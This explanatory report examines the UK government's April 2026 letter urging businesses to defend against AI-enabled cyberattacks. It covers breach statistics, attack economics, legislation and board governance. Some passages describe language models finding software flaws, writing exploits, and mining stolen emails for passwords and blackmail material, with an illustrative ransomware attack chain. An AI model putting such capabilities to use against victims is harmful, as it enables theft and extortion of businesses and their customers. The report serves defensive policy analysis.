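# The steps the UK government asked businesses to take against AI-enabled cyberattacks in April 2026

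## What the April 2026 letter said and asked for

On 15 April 2026, two British ministers published an open letter to the country's business leaders about cyberattacks that criminals carry out using artificial intelligence. They were Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, whose post spanned the Cabinet Office and the Home Office. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) asked every business to treat cyber security as a matter for the board, obtain the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate, follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and join its free Early Warning service. The NCSC is the UK's technical authority on cyber security and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

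The letter has no legal force. The ministers "ask" and "urge" businesses to act, but they set no deadline and mention no penalty. They do not request an acknowledgement, although an earlier ministerial letter to large companies did. Legal duties would come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant for critical services such as hospitals and energy supply. The bill is unlikely to be enforced before 2028, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026).

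### An attack from entry to damage

Suppose the twelve staff of a letting agency connect to the office server from home through a small network device. The device's software has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. The manufacturer has issued a security update, or patch, that removes the flaw, but nobody at the agency has installed the patch. An attacker scans thousands of internet addresses for devices of that model, finds the agency's, and runs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. The attacker is now inside the network but has gained little else so far.

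On the server the attacker finds a file of saved passwords, one of which also opens the office manager's email. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second kind of proof at login, such as a code from a phone, would probably stop the attacker here, but the agency never switched it on. The attacker emails tenants from the manager's account with new bank details for the rent, and several of them pay. The attacker then copies the tenants' identity documents, including passports, deletes the backups, which are on the same server, encrypts the remaining files so that the agency cannot open them, and demands a ransom. On Monday morning the agency cannot tell who owes rent, and it has to tell its tenants that their identity documents were stolen.

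A cyberattack is AI-enabled if a model does any of the work, whether finding the flaw, writing the exploit or composing the message to the tenants. An installed update, a second login step and a backup in another place would have helped the agency. Security professionals call such routine measures cyber hygiene, and the ministers' advice rests on the claim that they are still the right defence.

### The argument

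Kendall and Jarvis begin by saying that, for years, the most serious attacks relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals. They write that new AI models are becoming able to do work that used to need rare expertise, finding weaknesses in software and writing the code to exploit them, at a speed and scale that would have been impossible a year earlier. If they are right, the shortage of skilled people that used to limit the number of serious attacks is easing.

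The letter was prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that the AI company Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, as detailed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The ministers also cited an AISI estimate that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI measures something narrower than "capabilities" suggests: the length of hacking task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete alone with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for the doubling time, and Mythos then exceeded that trend.

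For the government's own part, the ministers point to AISI, the NCSC's guidance, the Bill, and a National Cyber Action Plan that they promised to publish "shortly". They say that government action alone will not be enough and that every business has a part to play. Their reason, for which they give no figures, is that criminals will also target ordinary companies of every size and sector, wherever defences are weakest.

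Kendall and Jarvis open by telling businesses that the threat is changing and that "the way we respond must change with it", but a page later they recommend the same cyber hygiene measures as for traditional threats. These statements are consistent if the change needed is for more businesses to take those measures, and to take them sooner. AISI drew a similar practical conclusion from the Mythos test, and recommended regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. In May, however, ministers were warning that traditional protections alone were no longer enough, according to *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences*, from Kendall's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

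### The three steps in detail

Each of the three steps contains several measures, eleven in total, some of them for businesses of a particular size or sector.

| Step | Measure | Intended businesses | Cost as the ministers state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Board | Discuss cyber risk at the next board meeting, then regularly | All | None stated |
| 1. Board | Use the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, government guidance on what boards should do about cyber risk | All | None stated |
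| 1. Board | Use the Cyber Action Toolkit, an NCSC tool that gives a small business a tailored list of protective steps | Smaller businesses | None stated |
| 1. Board | Plan and rehearse the response to a significant incident | All | None stated |
| 1. Board | Consider how cyber insurance can support response and recovery | All | Free insurance for small organisations that obtain Cyber Essentials |
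| 2. Basics | Obtain Cyber Essentials, which certifies five basic technical controls | All | "Neither expensive nor difficult" for most businesses |
| 2. Basics | Build Cyber Essentials requirements into supply chains | All | None stated |
| 2. Basics | Use the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), the NCSC's detailed framework for judging cyber resilience | Large organisations | None stated |
| 3. NCSC | Follow NCSC advice, training and guidance | All | Free |
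| 3. NCSC | Look out for advice from the sector's regulator | Regulated sectors | None stated |
| 3. NCSC | Join Early Warning, which tells an organisation of possible attacks on its network | All | Free |

The letter contains no sums in pounds, and the steps it asks for make very different demands. The toolkit is free to use, but a rehearsal takes senior people away from their work, and checking suppliers can involve a lot of correspondence. The ministers also left out the conditions for the free insurance. ITPro's *Government urges large enterprises to shore up defenses*, which reported on the earlier letter to large companies, explained that the insurance comes automatically to UK organisations that certify the whole organisation and have an annual turnover below £20 million.

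The April letter more or less combined the steps set out in two letters from 2025 and gave a new reason to take them. The first, the UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security* (2025), went to the chairs and chief executives of leading companies in October 2025. Its six signatories, including Kendall and Jarvis, made three requests: use the governance code, join Early Warning and require suppliers to have Cyber Essentials. They also asked companies to rehearse for a destructive attack, and mentioned the CAF. Six weeks later, the UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security to small businesses* (2025) recommended starting with the Cyber Action Toolkit and then moving on to Cyber Essentials, which comes with free insurance.

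The letter and its cover page differ on who should use the governance code. In the letter, Kendall and Jarvis urge "you and your board" to use the code, whatever the size of the company, and add that smaller businesses should also use the toolkit. On 22 April the government put a summary of the steps on the letter's web page. This cover page of Kendall and Jarvis's *AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends the code for larger businesses and the toolkit for smaller ones, though it still says that smaller businesses "should also use" the toolkit. The director of a twenty-person company who reads both pages cannot be sure whether the code is meant for companies like theirs. The cover page is probably closer to what the government wants, since it restores the division between the two letters of 2025. It is also much shorter, and omits rehearsal, insurance and the CAF.

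### How others passed it on

Many business owners will have learned of the letter through a newspaper, a trade body or a law firm, and what they learned depended on the source. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, written for the paper's largely British Asian readership, gives one of the fuller accounts. It covers insurance, supply chains, the promised advice from regulators and rehearsing for incidents. It leaves out the Cyber Action Toolkit, the free insurance and the CAF. The first two omissions are serious for the owner of a small shop or restaurant, because those parts of the letter were meant for small businesses.

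Eastern Eye also described the threat in stronger terms than the ministers did. Its summary described new models finding vulnerabilities and generating exploit code "without human expertise", while the ministers had written, more carefully, that models were becoming capable of work that previously required *rare* expertise. The difference matters for judging who can now mount an attack. In the Mythos test, AISI staff explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

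techUK, the trade association of the technology industry, cut more than Eastern Eye did. The list in techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) consists of the governance code for boards, Cyber Essentials, NCSC advice and Early Warning. Rehearsal, insurance and supply chains are gone, along with the separate provisions for small and large organisations. Early Warning comes out blurred as well: techUK presents it as help in considering what to do before an incident escalates, when the useful thing about the service is that it notifies an organisation of a possible attack.

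In its response, techUK thought the government was right to be concerned. It said industry had expected for years that AI could transform cyber security for both defenders and attackers, and had developed standards with this in mind, but that vulnerabilities could now be found at a new speed and scale. Business leaders, it said, could no longer treat the matter as an abstract risk. The association also pointed to a companion letter in the *Financial Times*, in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, urged organisations to raise their basic level of security.

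Other summaries omitted different parts of the letter. *Building cyber resilience*, from the employers' organisation CBI, is the only one of these five accounts to mention the CAF, but it omits Early Warning. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* covers rehearsal and insurance but not supply chains. It also attributes the letter to Kendall alone and calls her the business secretary. *Cyber Security*, from the law firm Wiggin, covers rehearsal and supply chains but not insurance. All five accounts mention board attention, Cyber Essentials and the NCSC, but they tend to omit advice for businesses of a particular size. Only Computer Weekly's mentions the toolkit, which the government built for small firms.

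### Who is responsible now

When the letter was sent in April, DSIT included both the officials who make cyber security policy and AISI. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and dismissed Kendall in July 2026. The cyber policy team moved, with its staff and funding, to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to DCMS (2026). AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The NCSC did not move. It still writes the technical guidance and runs Early Warning, while DCMS is responsible for cyber security policy and AISI tests the models.

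So far there are only opinions on whether the split does any harm. In SC Magazine UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic doubted that AI policy and cyber policy would stay coordinated in separate departments. Jamie Akhtar, who runs the security company CyberSmart, expected some disruption but no deliberate change of policy. The government has continued its requests to business. In July it launched a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, with three actions close to those in the letter, and DCMS counted more than 140 signatories by September. In October the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and DCMS jointly issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). It quotes the Cyber Minister, Liz Lloyd, who had co-signed the letter to small businesses a year before.

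The government postponed the National Cyber Action Plan in July, when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and then missed a mid-November date for publishing it. By the end of November, more than seven months after Kendall and Jarvis had promised the plan would come shortly, officials were aiming for 9 December, several people familiar with it told Martin.

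## Why the letter addressed businesses of every size

Kendall and Jarvis claimed that criminals will target companies "of every size, in every sector", wherever defences are weakest. They gave no argument for this, but there are at least three. AI may have made small victims worth an attacker's time. Businesses also depend on each other so much that an attack on one can hurt thousands. And cyber security law does not cover most firms, so ministers could do little except ask them to act.

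### From the largest companies to all companies

Ministers had widened the audience for their letters over six months. The recipients of their October 2025 letter included the FTSE 350, roughly the 350 largest companies listed in London. The UK government cited recent cyber incidents as the reason for its 26 November letter to small businesses, which ministers sent to trade bodies and business organisations and encouraged them to pass on. Neither letter was really meant for medium-sized companies, most of which are too small for the first and too big for the second. The April letter was the first of the three to include them.

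### What an attack costs the attacker

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), published eleven months before the letter, gives the best statement of the cost argument. It starts from a trade-off that has protected small victims for years. A criminal could spend weeks on one valuable target, such as a bank, or launch the same crude attack at millions of people, but could almost never combine the two. A tailored attack needs someone to read the victim's files, work out what they are worth and decide what to threaten, and few small victims would pay enough to cover that person's time.

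They express the attacker's position in a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

An attacker has to cover the cost of finding a flaw before making any money from it, and then recover that cost from all the victims together, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. If a language model can find flaws for very little money, obscure programs also become worth attacking, such as a booking system that only a few hundred dental practices use. The work of attacking each victim reduces the profit from that victim, and a model can do much of that work too.

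Carlini and his co-authors tested the second idea on half a million emails from employees of Enron, the American energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and about three in ten of its hits were wrong. A language model found more than 600, and fewer than one in twenty of its hits were wrong. The model cost $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the scanner, but by their calculation it was still the better choice if a stolen password was worth more than 40 cents. Without human help, a model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

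Mistakes matter less to a criminal than to most users of AI. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the income and carries on. In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues still thought that models were worse than human experts at finding vulnerabilities and that some of their attacks cost too much for wide use, though they expected prices to keep falling. The gap between models and human experts has also narrowed considerably since then, as AISI's results for Mythos showed.

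An example shows what a fall in cost does to the choice of victim. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Illustrative example | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 2% |
| Payment if it succeeds | £4,000 | £500,000 |
| Expected gain per attempt | £200 | £10,000 |
| Cost without AI, at £30 an hour | £300 (10 hours) | £6,000 (200 hours) |
| Expected profit without AI | −£100 | £4,000 |
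| Cost with AI | £50 (1 hour and £20 for the model) | £1,000 (20 hours and £400 for the model) |
| Expected profit with AI | £150 | £9,000 |

If an attempt costs £300 and has a 5% chance of success, a criminal without AI has no financial reason to attack a small firm unless it would pay more than £6,000. AI lowers that threshold to £1,000, so every similar firm that would pay between £1,000 and £6,000 becomes a possible victim.

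The large firm is still the better target, however, because with AI an hour of the criminal's time earns £480 there and £180 at the small firm. A gang short of people will therefore attack large firms first. It will turn to small ones when it runs out of large firms it can get into, or when the model needs so little supervision that the gang's time no longer limits how many attacks it can make. The cost argument gives small firms reason to expect more attacks than before, but not more than large firms get.

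In the same example, stronger defences can make the small firm unprofitable to attack. Suppose it installs its updates and switches on MFA, and the chance of success drops from 5% to 1%. The expected gain is now £40, less than the £50 the attempt costs, so the criminal does better elsewhere. But if the cost of an attempt later falls to £20, the firm is worth attacking again, even though its defences are no worse.

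Some informed opinion supports the idea that criminals take whatever is open to them. In early 2025, the defence think tank RUSI held a workshop on ransomware, which encrypts or steals data for a ransom, with 38 participants, most of them senior people from industry. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that some participants thought most ransomware attackers are opportunistic and do not single out the UK. These are the views of only some of the people at one workshop.

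Criminals' income, by contrast, has been falling. According to figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, cited by Help Net Security, ransomware gangs received about $820 million worldwide in 2025, the second annual fall in a row, and fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest share on record. In the example, a victim's refusal to pay has the same effect as a stronger defence, because it reduces the expected gain. It could drive some criminals out of the business, but it could also push others to attack more victims at a lower cost each, which AI makes easier.

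### Reported attacks by size of firm

The ministers' claim requires that at least some small firms are being attacked. The main evidence on this is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published two weeks after their letter. The research company Ipsos carried out the survey for DSIT and the Home Office between August and December 2025, several months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The technical report for the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) explains that the series uses random probability sampling and is designed to represent businesses of all sizes. This makes it more reliable than the surveys that security companies run among their own customers or online panels.

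| Size of business | Employees | Reported a breach or attack in the past 12 months | Victim of a cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1–9 | 42% | 17% |
| Small | 10–49 | 46% | 24% |
| Medium | 50–249 | 65% | 41% |
| Large | 250 or more | 69% | 48% |
| All businesses | | 43% | 19% |

The last column includes only incidents that meet the legal definition of a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the Home Office's counting rules. The overall figure of 43% represents about 612,000 businesses. The average is close to the figure for micro businesses because most British businesses are that size.

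The figures support the claim about "every size" well, since even among the smallest firms about two in five noticed an attack within a year. They give less support to the claim about the weakest defences, because the share rises with size in both columns and large firms generally have better defences. Medium-sized businesses, which the 2025 letters largely overlooked, have nearly the same rate as large ones.

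Small firms probably report fewer attacks than large ones partly because they notice fewer. The survey can count only attacks that a business identified and was willing to report, and a firm of five people with no IT staff will miss things that a security team would catch. The year before, the overall rate had fallen from 50% to 43%. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) put this down mainly to fewer micro and small businesses *identifying* phishing, deceptive messages that try to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. The share of small businesses identifying phishing fell from 49% to 42%. The survey cannot show whether they received fewer such messages or the messages had become harder to recognise.

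Large firms also have more people to attack, and the survey counts a firm if it identified even one attack. If every employee in the country ran the same independent risk, and 42% of five-person firms reported an attack, then practically 100% of firms with 250 people would report one. The actual figure for large firms is 69%, so the risk per employee may well be higher in small firms. The gap could also arise because large firms filter out many messages before anyone sees them, or because the person who answered the survey had not heard about every incident.

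Phishing makes up most of what the survey measures. It reached 38% of all businesses, and 51% of the businesses that had any breach or attack experienced only phishing. Only 3% of businesses were victims of a cyber crime other than phishing. DSIT estimates that businesses suffered about 5.19 million cyber crimes in the year. About 70,000 of these, or just over 1%, did not involve phishing.

Sending the same phishing email to one more firm cost almost nothing long before language models existed, so the 42% figure for micro businesses is no evidence that AI has made them worth attacking. If the cost argument is right, there should be more of the attacks that used to take skilled work, such as breaking into a network or tailoring a demand to a victim's files. There was no sign of an increase by the end of 2025. Crimes other than phishing affected 3% of businesses in the survey published in 2024,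 4% in the next and 3% in the latest. The share of businesses hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. The people whom Ipsos interviewed in depth did say that phishing seemed to have become easier for attackers. A survey of 2026 will be a better test, because it will cover the months after models such as Mythos appeared.

Most of the incidents also cost little, with the median business putting the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0. In the most expensive 5% of cases, the cost was at least £4,000 for micro and small businesses and £10,000 for medium and large ones. DSIT warns that very costly incidents are so rare and varied that a survey of this size has trouble measuring them. A small firm that reads only the median could therefore underestimate how much a bad attack would cost it.

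Small firms' defences did not clearly improve over the year. The share of micro businesses that required two-factor authentication (a form of MFA) rose from 35% to 43%. But the share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%. Both were about where they had been two years earlier.

### One attack and thousands of losses

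An attack on a single company can do more damage than all these minor incidents together. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped production at its UK factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025 after a cyberattack, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. JLR's UK factories normally build around 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*.

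The £1.9 billion is an estimate made while the company was still recovering. The centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom, according to ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack*, and the final cost could be higher if the attack damaged the systems that run the factory equipment. The centre rated the attack category 3 on a five-point scale.

The Independent adds that JLR itself would bear more than half of the cost. That leaves less than £950 million for other organisations, or under £190,000 each on average if 5,000 shared it. Losses varied widely, and Hallam reported that suppliers suffered in particular. Losing even a fraction of £190,000 in five weeks could put a small parts maker out of business.

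Ministers have good reason to worry about such connections, but JLR is an awkward example to use in a letter to small firms, because the harm spread outwards from a very large company. A firm that makes seats for one carmaker has nobody to sell them to when the production line stops, however good its own security is. Better security at JLR would have helped the suppliers, as would enough cash and other customers to survive a month without orders, but Cyber Essentials would have given them neither.

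An attack on a supplier can also harm its customers. When attackers hit Synnovis, which provides blood tests and other pathology services to the NHS, hospitals had to cancel about 11,000 appointments, at an estimated cost to the public of £32.7 million, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Stronger defences at Synnovis could have protected the hospitals.

In a third kind of case, the attacker gets into customers' systems through their supplier. The government is most concerned about managed service providers, companies that run other firms' IT or security remotely. In the House of Lords debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the government said that these providers have deep access to their customers' systems and are becoming a more attractive entry point. One successful attack on a provider can give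 the attacker access to many of its customers.

This is a strong reason for some small firms to improve their security, and it is also why the letter asks businesses to require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers. But how much it applies to a firm depends on which other companies' systems it can access, which has little to do with its size. A two-person IT company that holds administrator passwords for forty clients is a serious risk to all of them. A bakery that delivers sandwiches to a bank has no login to the bank's network, so a criminal who takes over the bakery's computer can do little more to the bank than send it a false invoice.

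There is little evidence on how often attackers use these routes. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* cites a survey by the manufacturers' organisation Make UK, which found that 30% of UK manufacturers had an incident affecting their own business or their supply chain in the previous twelve months. The figure combines direct attacks and knock-on effects, so it does not show how many attackers came in through a supplier.

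### Whom the law covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend regulations from 2018 that already place security duties on operators in health care, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure. Those regulations also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* lists the additions:

- medium and large managed service providers, though not all of them;
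- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner;
- companies that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electrical load in consumer appliances;
- "critical suppliers", which regulators could designate one by one if disruption at the supplier would seriously affect the economy or daily life.

The thresholds exclude nearly all small businesses, though a small firm could in principle become a critical supplier. Many very large businesses do not belong to a listed sector. Car manufacturing is not listed, so the Bill would not have placed duties on JLR as a carmaker. MPs questioned in June why food is not listed either, and the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) page includes a letter from the minister Kanishka Narayan explaining the omission. The question has since become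 more pressing. ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* describes attacks on European supermarket chains in which the attackers changed refrigeration temperatures and spoiled the food.

The Bill may still affect firms it does not cover. Mondaq expects regulated companies to ask more of their suppliers and insurers to adjust their requirements. A small supplier could then have contractual obligations that the law does not impose on it.

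The Bill has moved slowly. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. The Lords held their general debate on 14 July and began examining it line by line on 1 September. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed an amendment on 19 October so that it could learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details left to later regulations.

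In mid-November the Bill was still in the Lords, with a major vote due on 24 November. Eight days before the vote, the Lords' National Resilience Committee said the Bill fell short and urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber security regulation, as Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. Whatever the result, the Bill did not yet require any business to do anything in December 2026.

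A second set of planned rules also distinguishes businesses by size. On 3 December the government said it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and make medium and large businesses report ransomware attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026). These businesses would have 72 hours to report an attack and would have to submit a further report after 28 days. Officials originally wanted every victim to report, as Martin (2026) explained in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. The rules are not yet law, and the government plans to include them in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

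Participation would again be voluntary for smaller firms. The Cabinet Office promises £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use the NCSC's services. It says that more than 300 businesses voluntarily reported ransomware in the past year. The breaches survey found that 1% of businesses suffered ransomware, which would mean around 14,000 victims. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that very few victims report attacks unless they have to.

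The payment ban could push attackers towards private companies that are still free to pay, according to Help Net Security, which would give ordinary firms another reason to prepare. But this effect depends on criminals choosing victims by sector, and the participants in the RUSI workshop who called them opportunistic doubted that most do. An attacker who simply looks for unpatched devices would not switch from hospitals to private companies because of the ban.

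### Attacks by states on critical services

The strongest argument against giving every business equal attention is that the most dangerous attacks may have little to do with ordinary firms. In November 2026 the NCSC warned that operators of critical infrastructure face AI-powered threats from groups linked to Russia, China and other hostile states, as ITPro reported. Its head, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. The National Resilience Committee was also referring to states when it called the UK underprepared for potentially catastrophic risks. Martin reports that it named Russia, China and Iran.

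The cost argument does not apply to a group that wants to be able to switch off a country's electricity, because such a group does not weigh a ransom against the hours an attack takes. Carlini and colleagues limited their analysis to criminals who want money, and they thought that the models of 2025 would add little to what states could already do. The NCSC's warning suggests that their assessment of states no longer holds.

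It is less clear how far the most serious incidents are concentrated in critical services. TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) reports that the NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in one year, up from 89 the year before, but this total does not separate power companies from retailers, or attacks by states from attacks by criminals. Much of the other evidence consists of warnings about what hostile states could do. These warnings deserve weight because the NCSC sees intelligence that outsiders do not, but they do not measure how many organisations have been attacked.

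The most expensive cyberattack in British history hit the carmaker JLR, and Computer Weekly links it to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose hacking collective. It fits neither the risk from states nor the small losses that most firms report. The government's general approach, with legal duties for critical services and requests for everybody else, is a reasonable response to both of those. It is least convincing for companies of JLR's size, which can cost the economy nearly £2 billion when they stop operating and whose security the government still leaves largely to their own boards.

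## Board responsibility, rehearsed response plans and insurance

The first of the three steps is for the people who run a company. Kendall and Jarvis warned them that cyber security is "not an issue to delegate to your IT team and forget about". Directors may still leave the daily work to specialists, but they have to keep asking about the results.

### Decisions that IT staff cannot make

Take an imaginary wholesaler of kitchen equipment with 40 employees, which loses £10,000 of profit for every day its order system is down. After a ransomware attack, its IT contractor could rebuild the system in five days, or in one day if the firm paid £8,000 a year for a standby copy. The standby would save four days, or £40,000, in a year with an attack and nothing in any other year. On average it pays for itself only if the chance of an attack in a given year is above 20%:

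£8,000 ÷ (4 days × £10,000 a day) = 20%

Only 1% of businesses reported ransomware in DSIT's latest survey. At that rate the standby would save an average of £400 a year, which doesn't seem to justify buying it on its own. But the average is a poor guide if five days without deliveries would lose the firm its biggest customer, and the standby would also help after a fire. The contractor can estimate how many days a recovery takes, and the accountant what each day costs. Only the directors can decide whether the firm should live with the risk, because they know what else it could do with £8,000.

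Old equipment raises the same problem. The NCSC's *Cyber Security Toolkit for Boards*, a guide for directors of medium and large organisations, explains that many incidents result from vulnerabilities in older systems or in the systems of a company the organisation has bought. These systems are often worth so little that everyone has overlooked them. An IT manager can warn that a machine no longer gets security updates, but usually cannot approve the money to replace it. One small health and social care business told DSIT's interviewers that, in the current economy, it could not just spend £18,000 on new computers.

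### The five principles of the governance code

In its *Code of Practice call for views*, which consulted on a draft of the code, the UK government argued that many senior leaders were failing to act responsibly on cyber risk. The final version, the *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), contains 22 actions under five principles. Sixteen of the actions require directors to "gain assurance" of something, which means getting confirmation that a system, process or control works, often through an audit or an outside check. Under the code, directors therefore mostly check other people's work, and how well they do so depends largely on the evidence they insist on seeing. The NCSC's toolkit for boards suggests what to ask for.

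The government designed the code for medium and large organisations but says small ones should try to apply its principles. This largely resolves the inconsistency between the April letter and its cover page about who should use the code.

**A. Risk management.** Directors identify the systems, information and services the company cannot do without. They agree which senior person owns cyber risk, decide how much risk to accept, and check that the company regularly assesses its risks, including those from suppliers. As evidence, they can ask for an up-to-date inventory of systems with a named owner for each, the results of monthly spot checks on the inventory, and a risk assessment by an independent company. The NCSC advises boards to be specific about the risks they accept. A board might refuse any significant risk to personal data but tolerate a day without email, a website failure and some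 risk to financial data. Because a single attack can cause all three of the tolerated problems, the board also needs to consider whether the company could survive them in the same week.

**B. Strategy.** The company needs a plan for dealing with these risks. Directors check that it fits the wider business strategy and the level of risk they have accepted, meets legal duties, has enough money and staff, and is working. They should get regular progress reports and be able to trace each new security measure to the risk it reduces. The NCSC also suggests looking back at a past decision, such as letting staff use their own devices for work, to see whether the company discussed security before making it or only afterwards.

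**C. People.** Directors promote good security habits, check that policies are clear and training is effective, and take training themselves. They are responsible for the security of the devices and data they use. If they ignore the rules or ask for exemptions, staff will conclude that the rules are optional. Criminals also impersonate directors, because junior employees are reluctant to question a request from the boss. To judge training, a board should ask how many people reported a test phishing email as well as how many clicked on it. If the board welcomes only low incident numbers, staff have a reason not to report incidents.

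**D. Incident planning, response and recovery.** The company needs a plan for responding to and recovering from an attack, and has to rehearse it at least once a year with the relevant people inside and outside the organisation. During an incident, directors take responsibility for their legal duties, such as reporting, and help with critical decisions and public statements. Afterwards they check that the company has reviewed what happened and changed its plans. Directors should read the plan and a report on the latest exercise.

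**E. Assurance and oversight.** Both an executive and a non-executive director should have defined responsibility for cyber security. The board should require a formal report at least every quarter, with a tolerable range for each measure, and talk regularly to the head of security. It should also check that audits cover cyber security and that senior executives know their legal duties. One measure the NCSC suggests is the time taken to install security updates. Directors can ask more specific questions about a report that nine of 200 computers missed the company's deadline than about a general rating of "good".

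A company can tick all 22 boxes and still be easy to attack. The NCSC warns that compliance with common standards can hide very weak security. Similarly, an interviewee at a small professional firm told DSIT that the firm's leaders "just want to tell clients we are secure".

### Small firms and the Cyber Action Toolkit

In a firm of six people, the owner does the board's job and quite possibly runs the IT as well. The NCSC built the Cyber Action Toolkit for firms like this, separately from its toolkit for boards. The owner answers a few questions and receives an action plan based on the firm's size, sector and risks, according to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *NCSC Cyber Action Toolkit*. The plan starts with the actions that achieve the most for the least effort, as techUK explains in *New NCSC toolkit helps small businesses take first steps*.

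The plan has three layers. The first, Foundation, includes securing email accounts and devices and using a password manager. The second, Improver, includes removing unnecessary user accounts, learning to spot an attack, and checking the antivirus software and firewall. The third, Enhanced, adds further protection, and the NCSC hopes firms will then go on to Cyber Essentials. Each action is divided into small steps, which the owner marks off to earn rewards.

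The NCSC's *Motivating small organisations to take action* describes a test of this design with 67 businesses that had fewer than ten employees. They had two weeks to complete as many of about 17 steps as they chose. Those using the NCSC's older Small Business Guide completed 1.38 steps on average. Breaking the same kind of advice into short actions made almost no difference (1.48), but businesses using the toolkit, which added progress tracking and rewards, completed 4.00. The NCSC paid the participants, who reported their own progress.

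A five-month unpaid trial followed. Firms that completed at least one step completed 7.9 on average, nearly twice as many as before. But this version had more steps, about 30, so the share completed rose only from 24% to 26%. The average excludes visitors who completed no steps, and many users were already interested in security. In a separate check of six firms, an adviser found that they had correctly carried out 93% of the 133 steps they had marked as done.

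Owners who use the toolkit seem to understand it but typically complete only about a quarter of it. The NCSC assumes that each completed step makes a firm more resilient, but it did not measure whether users suffered fewer attacks. It aimed to reach about 20,000 small organisations by April 2026, less than 0.4% of the 5.5 million in the UK.

### Planning for an attack

The NCSC distinguishes three kinds of plan: an incident response plan for the immediate reaction to an attack, a business continuity plan for keeping the company operating, and a disaster recovery plan for getting the systems running again. A small firm can fit all three on a few pages. Clifford Chance's *When the lights go out* (2025) recommends a concise plan, organised by role, that directors without technical knowledge can understand.

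The plan must set out who judges an incident's severity, who can make which decisions, and who contacts directors, suppliers and regulators. The authority to make decisions matters most outside office hours. An employee who sees files becoming unreadable on a Saturday evening could limit the damage by disconnecting the network, but may not dare to do so without permission if it would also take down the company's website.

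In its October 2025 letter, the UK government asked large companies to plan how they would continue operating and rebuild after a destructive attack. A firm should print its plan, because staff won't be able to open a copy stored only on a server that attackers have encrypted. The printed copy should include phone numbers for staff, the IT contractor, the insurer, the bank and the main customers. Staff also need a way to reach each other without company email, which may be down or accessible to the attackers. A messaging group on personal phones is enough if it is set up beforehand.

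At least one backup should be kept disconnected from the network so that an attacker cannot delete it. The firm should also practise restoring from it, because it cannot know how long that takes until it has tried. A complete list of systems also helps, since an overlooked computer can reinfect the others after they are restored.

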